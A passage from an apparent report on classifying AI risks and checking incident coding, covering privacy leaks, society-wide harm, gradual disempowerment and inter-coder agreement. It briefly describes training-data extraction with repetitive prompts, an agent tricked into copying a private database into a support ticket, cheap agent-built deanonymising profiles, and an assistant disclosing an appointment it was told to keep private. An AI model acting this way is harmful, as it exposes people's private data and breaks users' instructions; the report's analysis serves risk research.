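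Their evidence that the harms are serious is weaker than their evidence of neglect. Addiction to generative AI is not a formal diagnosis, and they concede that most of the studies they cite are surveys in which people report on themselves at a single point in time. One survey of more than 600 people linked dependence on AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike thinking critically are more likely to depend on AI. They also mention random assignment when describing the Polish colonoscopy study, but don't explain that the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised.

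They also cite a study of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it, with no significant gain in efficiency. This harm is separate from losing a skill, because these engineers had never acquired the skill. A before-and-after study of experts would miss this harm, and a scheme that lists only "deskilling" might miss it too.

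Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that chatbots ask users questions instead of giving finished answers, and that the system enforce limits on use. They tried the first idea on three simple requests, including one for a recipe, and the chatbot did ask more questions. Whether this would preserve anyone's skills is untested. The two proposals also address different problems. A time limit might help someone who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot, but it wouldn't help the man with chest pains, who needed only one answer.

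## Placing privacy loss and society-wide harm

Privacy loss and society-wide harm, such as the decline of a whole profession, are awkward to place in schemes that sort risks by cause, because each is a result that several causes can produce. For example, someone who confides in a companion chatbot leaves a record of their private life on a company's servers. If the record gets out, they lose privacy whether a hacker stole it, an employee sold it or the company published it by mistake.

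### Four routes to the same secret

Suppose a woman's managers learn that she is pregnant before she has told anyone at work. The table shows four ways AI could cause this.

| Route | What happens | Likely category by cause | MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of training data | A chatbot repeats a message she wrote in a support group, which had ended up in its training data. | Technical failure | 2.1 compromise of privacy |
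| Inference | Software that forecasts staff absences works it out from changes in her routine. | None fits well | 2.1 compromise of privacy |
| Surveillance | Managers use AI to search all their employees' messages for signs of pregnancy. | Misuse | 4.1 surveillance at scale |
| Exposure through an agent | Her AI assistant, which can read her calendar, declines a meeting and gives her antenatal appointment as the reason. | Technical failure or misalignment | 2.1 compromise of privacy |

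She suffers the same loss each time. A company that filed these incidents only by cause would spread them across several categories, and its records would contain no figure for privacy losses.

Leaks happen because models memorise some of the text they learn from. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test. Researchers take a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data, give the model the first 50, and see whether it produces the other 50 exactly. In an early case, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) dates to 2021, a South Korean chatbot called Lee Luda gave out the names, nicknames and home addresses of people whose text conversations it was trained on. A leak can also be misuse if somebody extracts the data on purpose. For example, simple, repetitive prompts were once enough to make ChatGPT output passages from its training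 data.

In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that researchers overrate the danger of word-for-word leaks from a model's initial training, because a model rarely memorises text it has seen only a few times. They worry more about fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train the model repeatedly on a smaller dataset that often includes users' data. They cite research in which fine-tuning raised the memorisation rate from 0–5% to 60–75%.

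A model can infer private facts that no one has written down. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of facts: those a search engine can find, those a model can infer from one text, and those an agent can assemble from several sources. In its example of the third kind, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with her name hidden and says that it is her first paper. Another of her posts, about food near campus, reveals which city she is in. An agent can combine the two posts with the conference's public list of papers to find her name.

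Chen and colleagues built an agent that compiles such profiles with over 90% accuracy, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each. They assume that a stranger starts with a person's full name and affiliation, from a site such as Google Scholar. Someone with few public traces would probably be harder to profile.

Chen and colleagues use contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to explain how the student lost privacy even though all her posts were public. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, taking into account who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. The student shared her good news with other users of the site, and a stranger used it to identify her.

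The absence-forecasting software shows why inference is hard to classify by cause. The software worked as intended, so there was no technical failure. The managers only wanted to plan shifts, and their plan didn't depend on exposing anybody, so it wasn't misuse either. A stalker who used AI to find out who was behind an anonymous account, however, would be misusing it. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), AI companies would struggle to block such a person, because the task consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless.

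Agents make privacy harder to protect. A chatbot's developer could protect it at one point, by filtering the answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that an agent can also expose data through its searches, the notes it keeps in memory and the messages it sends to other programs. An agent often has permission to read far more than its current task requires.

Whether an agent's disclosure is a technical failure or misalignment depends on its instructions. If the woman's assistant misjudged what a manager ought to know, the disclosure was a technical failure. If she had told it to keep her calendar private, and it understood this and disclosed the appointment anyway, it was misalignment. A disclosure can also result from misuse by an outsider. Mireshghallah and Li describe an attacker who tricked a coding agent into reading a private database and copying the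 contents into a support ticket.

### Keeping privacy in one piece

Solove (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, called privacy "a concept in disarray" and thought it too vague to guide courts and legislators. Solove, an American law professor, sorted the problems that people call privacy problems by what happens to the person or the information. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* has sixteen kinds in four groups:

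- **Collecting information:** surveillance and interrogation.
- **Processing it:** aggregation (combining facts about someone), identification, insecurity, secondary use (for a purpose the person did not agree to) and exclusion (giving people no notice or control).
- **Spreading it:** breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation of someone's identity, and distortion.
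- **Invading someone's life:** intrusion and interference with decisions.

None of this depends on AI, so *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the list as a baseline to find out what AI had changed. The researchers took 1,049 cases from AIAAIC, a database of AI incidents, of which 364 had a privacy label. They read about all 364 and kept the 310 in which an AI product in actual use had put people's privacy at risk. They also checked a random 69 of the 685 cases without the label and found 11 that belonged, which brought the sample to 321.

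Lee and colleagues stopped checking cases after 69 because the 11 privacy incidents among them contained no new kinds of risk. That is a reasonable way to build a list of kinds, but it makes the counts less reliable. If 11 of 69 is typical, the unchecked cases included roughly 100 more privacy incidents.

The result was twelve kinds of risk. Four of Solove's kinds had no incidents: interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality and interference with decisions. Lee and colleagues merged appropriation with distortion because the two always appeared together. They also added one kind, named after the discredited sciences of phrenology and physiognomy, for the use of AI to guess someone's character or sexual orientation from their face or voice.

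Incidents had about two and a half labels each on average. Intrusion (160 incidents), surveillance (150), exclusion (149) and identification (124) were by far the most common. Two coders who separately labeled 65 incidents agreed almost perfectly on the kinds of risk, with an average kappa of 0.94.

Lee and colleagues concluded that AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 93%. The high kappa doesn't apply to this figure, because the coders settled AI's role in each incident by discussion. But anyone sorting incidents can usefully ask whether the case would have been much the same with ordinary software. Mireshghallah and Li mention a database containing users' chats with the AI company DeepSeek's chatbot, which security researchers found open to the public in January 2025. The users lost privacy, but an online shop could have made the same mistake with its customers'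 orders.

The sample ends in August 2023, before agents with access to people's accounts were common. It contains no cases of blackmail, although criminals now use fake intimate images to blackmail people. The taxonomy still covers all four ways of learning the pregnant woman's secret. The leak, like the Lee Luda case, would count as insecurity, the absence forecast as aggregation, the search of messages as surveillance, and the assistant's reply as disclosure.

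Keeping privacy in one category helps a company see how often people lose it, but the company still has to choose a remedy. Lee and colleagues discuss two techniques that engineers often call "privacy-preserving": differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model's output, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. A developer could use federated learning to build a system that supposedly recognises criminals by their faces, and it would be just as intrusive as one trained on data gathered in one place. Anyone sorting these risks should therefore record how people lost their privacy as well as the loss itself.

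Research is spread very unevenly across these routes. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading technical conferences between 2016 and 2025.

| Subject | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Leaks of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of chats through the provider, such as breaches and unclear consent | 43.6% |
| Inference of private facts | 5.8% |
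| Leaks through agents and connected data | 2.0% |
| Gathering scattered facts about someone | 0.2% |

The classification was correct for 96% of the 50 papers checked. Mireshghallah and Li think research effort is seriously misallocated. The incidents partly support this view, since Lee and colleagues found only five in which AI itself had made stored data less secure, and only some of those involved leaks of training data. But leaks may be rare partly because so many people have worked on preventing them. The 0.2% is harder to defend, given how little a profile now costs.

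### What makes a harm society-wide

If managers discover that ten thousand women are pregnant, each of those women loses some privacy. Suppose other women then stop using online support groups, and the groups close. People whose secrets were never exposed have also lost a source of help, and compensating the ten thousand women would not reopen the groups.

Size alone doesn't make a harm society-wide. If one company's chatbot gives a million people wrong tax advice, the harm is large, but the company can correct the answer. Three features suggest that something more is going on:

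- **Feedback:** the effects strengthen their own causes.
- **Competition:** anyone who holds back alone loses out to those who don't.
- **No single culprit:** no one person or company caused the harm or could have prevented it.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin illustrates the last feature with petroleum. Burning oil has contributed to rising seas and polluted cities, but the harm comes from so many separate actions that nobody can blame any one of them.

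A publisher that stops hiring junior writers harms the people it would have hired. If it keeps hiring them while its rivals use AI, its books cost more to produce, so it is under pressure to stop hiring them too. When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop training for it and firms stop teaching it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Ten years later, few experienced writers are left, which gives publishers another reason to use AI.

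It is uncertain whether this will happen across the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. This suggests that economies find new work for people whose jobs disappear. But they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, while AI might eventually do the complex ones too. The steady share can't settle the matter, because it describes a period before any technology could do that. It could also hide harm to one group, such as young people finding it much harder to get a first job.

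**Concentration of power.** AI could make large companies easier to coordinate, which would let them grow further and leave markets with fewer competitors. A dominant company can then use its profits to lobby for rules that favor it. Nobody has to intend this outcome, since customers may just keep choosing the cheaper product. But people can also concentrate power deliberately. If a general uses AI to seize the government, the case is misuse, however many people it affects, because his plan depends on others losing power.

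### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, consider an extreme outcome of these processes. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system ever trying to seize power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and willing to take part.
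2. If AI does most of the work, that need disappears. Deliberate steering becomes weaker too, because a strike achieves little when the employer can use AI, and people without wages have less to spend.
3. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their work.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Voters might demand protection for their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence both politicians and public opinion.

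Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on investments or a basic income, but have less and less say in how the economy runs. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

People would surely notice some of this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would lose to competitors who didn't, and that the institutions they would use to resist would be weakening at the same time. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

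The argument's first step is its strongest, because it is easy to forget how much ordinary people's bargaining power depends on being needed. The argument is weaker as a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI remained worse than people at even a modest share of essential work, the people who do that work would keep some leverage. The reply about competition also applies less well to governments, which can set rules for all the companies in a country at once, though not for those abroad.

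Gradual disempowerment is difficult to classify because it starts like a change in the labour market and ends like a takeover. Chin treats it as a form of loss of control with no single defining event. Every system could be doing what its owner asked, so engineers might find no misaligned system. "Society-wide harm" is therefore the better label while the process is under way, and it suggests remedies such as taxes, competition law and protection for democratic institutions. If people eventually could no longer regain control, "loss of control" would also describe the outcome. A scheme that allows several labels should record both.

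### A separate category or a way of looking at every risk?

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that treating structure as a category causes confusion, and that Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant it as a perspective. They define structural factors as incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. Such incentives can contribute to almost any risk. For example, they can contribute to misuse if researchers who want recognition publish a model that others use for propaganda, or to accidents if developers who fear their competitors cut back on testing.

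They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, just as it makes no sense to ask what proportion of road accidents involve physics. A better question is how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

They accept that someone could still define a category for risks in which incentives are especially important, but warn that its boundaries would be vague. In a later comment, Clarke was more doubtful about the whole concept. He wrote that things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture. Sorting risks by whichever is "mostly" responsible seemed unclear and unnecessary to him.

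The category is still useful, however, because some of Clarke and Whittlestone's own examples need neither bad intent nor incompetence. AI might make surveillance so rewarding that privacy gradually disappears, or favour large companies until they dominate their markets. In a scheme with only misuse and accidents, these would go under "other" or be left out, and no department would be responsible for them. Justin argues that structural risks already receive less attention than misuse and misalignment. He also thinks they need attention earlier, since the only way to reduce them is to understand them well in advance and steer the main actors away from them.

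Grey and Segerie (2025) compromise in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They give systemic risks, such as mass unemployment and concentrated power, their own category alongside misuse and misalignment, but treat competitive pressure as an "amplifier" that makes risks in all three categories more likely and more severe.

This seems the best solution for most purposes, provided that the category describes a kind of result and a separate field records the incentives. The disappearance of junior writing jobs would then be a society-wide harm, with competition between publishers as a contributing cause. The Uber crash would remain a technical failure or a case of known risk, depending on the evidence, with "competition" in the second field. Researchers could then search that field for every incident in which competition played a part, which a single "structural" category would not allow.

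### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Grey and Segerie use "systemic" for society-wide effects, much as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. This definition excludes weapons and loss of control, even if they kill millions of people. The EU uses the word for large-scale risks from the most capable models, which include both.

Job losses are nearly the reverse case. They are plainly society-wide effects, but they would count under EU law only if someone could connect them to the most capable models, which is difficult if thousands of firms use many different systems.

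The difference matters most when one organization asks another for information. If a ministry asked an AI company for its assessment of "systemic risks", a team used to the International AI Safety Report's definition might send a study of employment, when the ministry wanted to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The ministry should ask about "society-wide effects of AI use" or "large-scale risks from the most capable models", and name the document whose definition it follows.

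## Classifying a set of incidents and checking the result

Two people who accept the same definitions can still put the same incident in different categories. Suppose a ministry has collected 1,000 news reports about AI incidents and wants to sort them into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, meaning society-wide effects. It could proceed in six steps:

1. Write a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives examples of borderline cases.
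2. Have two people (the coders) classify the same random sample without consulting each other.
3. Measure how far they agree, and read the reports on which they differ.
4. Revise the rules and test them on a new sample.
5. Classify the remaining reports.
6. Count.

The second sample has to be new because the coders will remember their decisions about the first, so coding it again would overstate their agreement.

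### Writing the codebook

A short definition is enough for the easy cases. For the hard ones, coders need examples that come with reasons. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have done so, and explain three of their decisions in detail:

- At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. This went under autonomy, because the police took away the student's freedom but caused no injury.
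- In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. This went under dignity and identity, not psychological harm, because the harm lay in how the pictures presented the girls to others.
- A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. This went under physical harm, because the researchers classified the outcome and recorded the emotional dependence separately, as the failure that led to it.

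A coder who later reads about another false alarm at a school can follow the first example. The examples also have to be consistent, which is hard. The study's appendix lists an Alexa speaker that suggested a child touch an electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, but an AI toy that tells a child to touch electrical components as an example of physical harm. A coder with a third case of this kind could justify either category.

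The codebook should also explain what to do when a report has too little detail to classify. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their incidents, or 8.4%. They left these out of the counts for individual harm but kept them in the other counts.

A small trial will reveal many of the gaps. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) presents a form for reporting attacks on AI systems, based on interviews with twelve experts. Two of the authors tried the form on 16 incidents and, before measuring agreement, changed its questions, sections and explanations.

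### Working out Cohen's kappa

The ministry now gives 100 of its reports to two coders. The results in this table are invented. Each row covers the reports that the first coder placed in one category and shows where the second coder put them.

| First coder | Second coder: misuse | Second coder: malfunction | Second coder: systemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | 7 | 3 | 50 |
| Malfunction | 7 | 25 | 3 | 35 |
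| Systemic | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 48 | 36 | 16 | 100 |

The coders agree on the 40, 25 and 10 reports along the diagonal. That makes 75 out of 100, so the observed agreement is 0.75.

The two coders would have agreed on some reports by chance. The first coder chose misuse for 50% of the reports and the second for 48%. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen misuse for 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24 of the reports. The same calculation gives 0.35 × 0.36 = 0.126 for malfunction and 0.15 × 0.16 = 0.024 for systemic risk. The sum, 0.39, is the proportion of reports on which they would be expected to agree by chance.

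Cohen's kappa compares how far the coders beat chance with how far they could have beaten it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.59

The coders therefore achieved about 59% of the possible improvement over chance. This is an estimate, because another 100 reports would have given a somewhat different result. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 45% to 73%. With 400 reports, the interval would be half as wide.

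The two coders' totals are almost identical (50 and 48, 35 and 36, 15 and 16), although they disagreed on a quarter of the reports. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two people classified the individual reports the same way. The disagreement might not matter for a chart of percentages, but it would matter if the ministry sent all the "misuse" cases to the police.

The table also shows which rules to revise. Of the 25 disagreements, 14 are between misuse and malfunction. If many of these reports describe someone tricking a chatbot into revealing data, one coder was probably thinking of the attacker and the other of the chatbot's weakness. A rule for such cases could remove much of the disagreement. Systemic risk was involved in fewer disagreements, but the coders applied it less reliably. Of the 21 reports for which at least one coder chose it, both chose it for only 10.

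Merging categories can raise kappa. If the ministry combines malfunction and systemic risk, the coders agree on 82 reports, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.64, but the ministry can no longer tell a chatbot's wrong answer from the loss of thousands of jobs. If it combines misuse and malfunction instead, the coders agree on 89 reports, but chance agreement rises to 0.74 and kappa falls slightly, to 0.58.

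Kappa can be very low when one category dominates. If two coders each find five cases of misuse among 100 reports, but never the same five, they agree on 90 reports and kappa is slightly below zero. The low score seems fair, since they did not agree on any case of misuse. In other cases, such as the Reddit study, a low score can seem harsh. It is best to publish the full table so that readers can judge.

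Many studies use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing answers and more than two coders. For the ministry's table, alpha is also 0.59. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The ministry's alpha is below both ranges, so the ministry should revise its rules before continuing.

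### How well coders agree in practice

Jiao and colleagues had two people separately code a random sample of 150 of their 1,331 incidents. The coders' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning the failure most directly involved in the harm. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag on incidents where the harm might not have fully happened. Both alphas are below 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

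The coders had particular trouble telling a "contextual norms violation", such as an AI system discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds, from a breach of regulations. This makes the exact counts doubtful for these two failure modes, which are the most common apart from malicious use, with 398 and 227 incidents. But both belong to a wider group of human, organisational and deployment failures, so confusing them does not change the group's total of 779 incidents (59%). Technical faults in the model account for only 196. The study's main conclusion, that harm to children mostly accompanies failures outside the model, is therefore probably more reliable than the count for any one failure mode.

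That conclusion also depends on the rule that each incident gets only one failure mode. The researchers classified the Almendralejo incident as malicious use, although they note that the app did not restrict making pictures of identifiable children. Counting contributing failures as well could have changed the proportions.

Bieringer and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which suits forms where coders can enter several labels. It divides the number of labels that two coders share by the number that either of them used. If one coder chooses "fraud" and "privacy" and the other chooses "fraud" and "security", they share one label out of three, so the index is 0.33. Three of the researchers completed the form for five incidents, and their average index was 0.71. This figure can't be compared with an alpha of 0.73 because the index doesn't subtract chance agreement, and five incidents are too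 few to support a firm conclusion. The coders disagreed most about the type of harm, and two of them had much less background in that subject than the third, so training might have helped more than new definitions.

All these coders belonged to the teams that wrote the rules and had spent months discussing what the categories meant. An official who receives only the codebook would probably agree with them less often than they agreed with each other. Slattery and colleagues recommend testing the MIT scheme with coders from outside their team, but they have not yet done so. An organization should run its own test before adopting the scheme.

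Kappa can also compare things other than coders, so readers who see only the number can misread it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.20 between two rankings of security risks, one by about 29 practitioners and one based on incidents. Lambros and Wilson help lead the project behind the Top 10, which is published by OWASP, a software security organization. Prompt injection (instructions that hijack a model) is first in the practitioners' ranking and twelfth in the incident-based one. The interval around the kappa runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. This kappa doesn't measure whether two people would give an incident the same label.

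### When a language model can do the coding

Coding thousands of incidents by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. The results vary a good deal depending on the question.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people and Claude 3.5 Haiku judge whether incidents matched a precisely worded question. For injuries involving self-driving cars, average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.56 between pairs of people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbot incidents, it was 0.68 between people and 0.81 between the model and a person. But on the part of the car question that covered only whether the right kind of event had happened, people agreed with one another at 0.80 and with the model at only 0.51. The test used three or four people per topic and a single run of the model, and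 Mengesha and colleagues call it no more than a sanity check.

Bieringer and colleagues had less success with ChatGPT, whose agreement with the human coders was around 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the coders themselves. They recommend using language models only to support human annotators.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports another test, in which GPT-4o sorted the risks in the MIT repository into the MIT scheme's seven domains. It chose the same domain as the MIT team 83% of the time. This is some evidence that the written definitions are clear to people outside the team, though the test used a model rather than people and did not cover the 24 subdomains. Some of GPT-4o's errors were debatable. For example, one entry described an ideal system being used for a purpose its creators did not intend, which GPT-4o classified as misuse and the MIT team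 had placed under system failures.

An average like 83% can hide categories where a model is nearly always wrong. Lambros and Wilson had three language models each sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope. They checked the models' precision, the share of incidents with a given label that belong under it. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the numerical indexes that some AI systems use to look up documents.

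A good human-checked sample can be used to correct the totals. Suppose a model labels 200 incidents as overreliance, and the sample shows that half of these labels are right, so the model has found 100 real cases. If the sample also shows that the model finds only 40% of all real cases (its recall), the true total is about 100 / 0.40 = 250. The corrected total is useful, but half of the 200 incidents on the list are still mislabeled, and 150 real cases are still missing from it.

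Lambros and Wilson make this kind of correction with a statistical model that also accounts for the uncertainty in precision and recall. After the correction, most categories could hold any of ten or more positions in the ranking. The figures are least reliable for the 342 incidents from the AIAAIC database, because all 323 hand checks of precision were on incidents from security databases. Misinformation ranks second in the incident ranking largely because of those 342.

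Some errors occur because the categories overlap. The OWASP scheme had separate categories for misinformation, abuse of AI as a weapon, and attacks that get past safety filters through video, and a fake video that spreads political lies fits all three. Lambros and Wilson found that human reviewers also struggled to tell these categories apart. A rule about which category takes priority would solve the problem, as would allowing several labels per incident, but a better model would not.

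The models also need an option for incidents that fit no category. One classifier that Lambros and Wilson tested never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the human-checked sample belonged there. A newer model applied that label to about half of those cases.

The ministry could reasonably let a language model classify its remaining reports once people agree with one another on the categories and the model agrees with them on a sample that nobody used to adjust its instructions. It should check agreement separately for each category. The reports also have to contain the facts needed to classify them. A news report usually states whether a car hit someone, but seldom whether an AI agent understood its instructions. People should still read every report in the rare or serious categories, where a few errors can change the total.

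Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on each item and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This can correct mistakes that appear in only one run, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The ministry would have to test whichever model it chose, and repeat the test if the provider updated it.

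### Why the counts can mislead

Even if every label is right, the number of reports is not the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines three things: how much people use AI systems in ways that could cause harm (the exposure), how often that use causes harm, and how likely the harm is to be noticed and reported. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

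The number of reported incidents triples if three times as many people use a product, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harm (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). A reader who saw only that number might conclude that the product had become three times as dangerous.

For most kinds of harm, the database probably records only a small share of cases. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If 70% of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, only about 12% would reach the database. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries are the most likely to be recorded. If a credit-scoring system quietly penalised people from certain postcodes in a country without much English-language news, it might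 never appear.

The child-related incidents show the same bias. Jiao and colleagues counted 316 cases of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but they warn that these figures describe what becomes public, not which harm is more common. A fake nude picture can lead to a police report and a news story, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot involves no single event to report.

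How a database collects its reports also affects its size. By July 2026, according to Bieringer and colleagues, the OECD's monitor had more than 16,600 entries and the AI Incident Database more than 1,500. Mengesha and colleagues explain much of the difference:

- The OECD monitor uses language models to pick out relevant events from a news service. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a court case months after an accident can become a new entry. At an earlier count, more than a third of its entries were hazards, where harm was only plausible.
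- The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who send in articles and on human editors who combine them. At the time of that count, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions, so the database partly reflects what these people read. It also accepts near misses as incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. In their main example, they count the conversations each year in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, though the count depends heavily on the source.

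| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: harms in matching entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: separate cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The large rise in the first row comes almost entirely from two entries that describe a pattern instead of a single event. One covers an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers chatbot characters designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Removing duplicates and overviews like these by hand reduces the OECD monitor's 77 entries to three cases.

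The estimates in the last two rows come from surveys, traffic figures and data published by OpenAI. By these estimates, conversations seeking support tripled while harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", their term for growing exposure with a falling harm rate. Their other labels are "escalating", "concentrating" (fewer people exposed, but at greater risk), "receding" and "unclassifiable".

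The fall in the harm rate is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of only 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". They had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps. The absolute numbers, which are in the millions, are less credible than the direction of the trend. They are probably too high because OpenAI measured harmful responses in "challenging" conversations, and the estimate applies those rates to all conversations about self-harm.

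Better data exist for self-driving cars, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven grew from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The mileage is partly extrapolated, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the trend.

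The method works less well for crimes. Criminals don't report how many people they have tried to deceive, and failed attempts rarely become known. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by using a rough substitute for the number of people targeted. A rise in reported cases like the one in Schwyz could therefore mean that there were more attempts, that the fake voices were more convincing, or that more victims realised the voice was fake.

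### What developers, researchers and journalists record

Different groups also record different risks. Rao and colleagues used the seven MIT domains to compare the risks recorded by developers, by researchers and in news reports. The developers' risks came from model cards, the descriptions that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. The researchers' risks came from the MIT repository, which then had 967 entries, and the news reports came from the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents as of January 2025.

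| MIT domain | Developers | Researchers | News incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction, including overreliance | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

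Developers mostly write about what they can observe while building and testing a model, such as biased output or trouble with long texts. They rarely mention fraud, which made up 15% of the news incidents. One model card for a video generator lists the risk "outputs realistic faces" but doesn't explain how a criminal might use them.

Of about 461,000 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risk, and roughly 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. Developers also copy from one another. The percentages for developers are based on 37,401 mentions of risk, but only 2,863 remained after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates. A paragraph from one popular model can therefore count many times, so the first column partly shows which cards people copy.

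Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook misuse and misinformation. On misuse, the evidence is strong for developers, whose figure is 4%, compared with 22% for news incidents. It is weaker for researchers, whose figure is 17%, because the MIT team labeled their risks by hand while GPT-4o labeled the news incidents. In the test against the MIT labels, GPT-4o wrongly labeled 32 risks as misuse, more than it wrongly assigned to any other domain. If it did the same with the news reports, some of the five-point gap between researchers and the news comes from the difference in labeling method.

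The comparison also treats news reports as the record of real harm, although journalists overlook some harms too. A deepfake of a politician makes a good story, while a slow decline in junior jobs may not produce a single report that names an AI system. Rao and colleagues recognise this and regard the researchers' attention to social and economic harm as forward-looking.

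## Ranking the categories and attaching duties to them

Governments and companies can't give every category equal attention, so they rank them, and some rankings end up in laws and company rules. In the June 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT scheme.

### How the experts rated 24 risks

Each expert rated only the subdomains they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each subdomain, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For example, 50 points on level 3, 30 on level 4 and 20 on level 5 give an average severity of 3.7.

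They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds of rating and revision.

The scale covered ten areas of harm. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
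|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Up to $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
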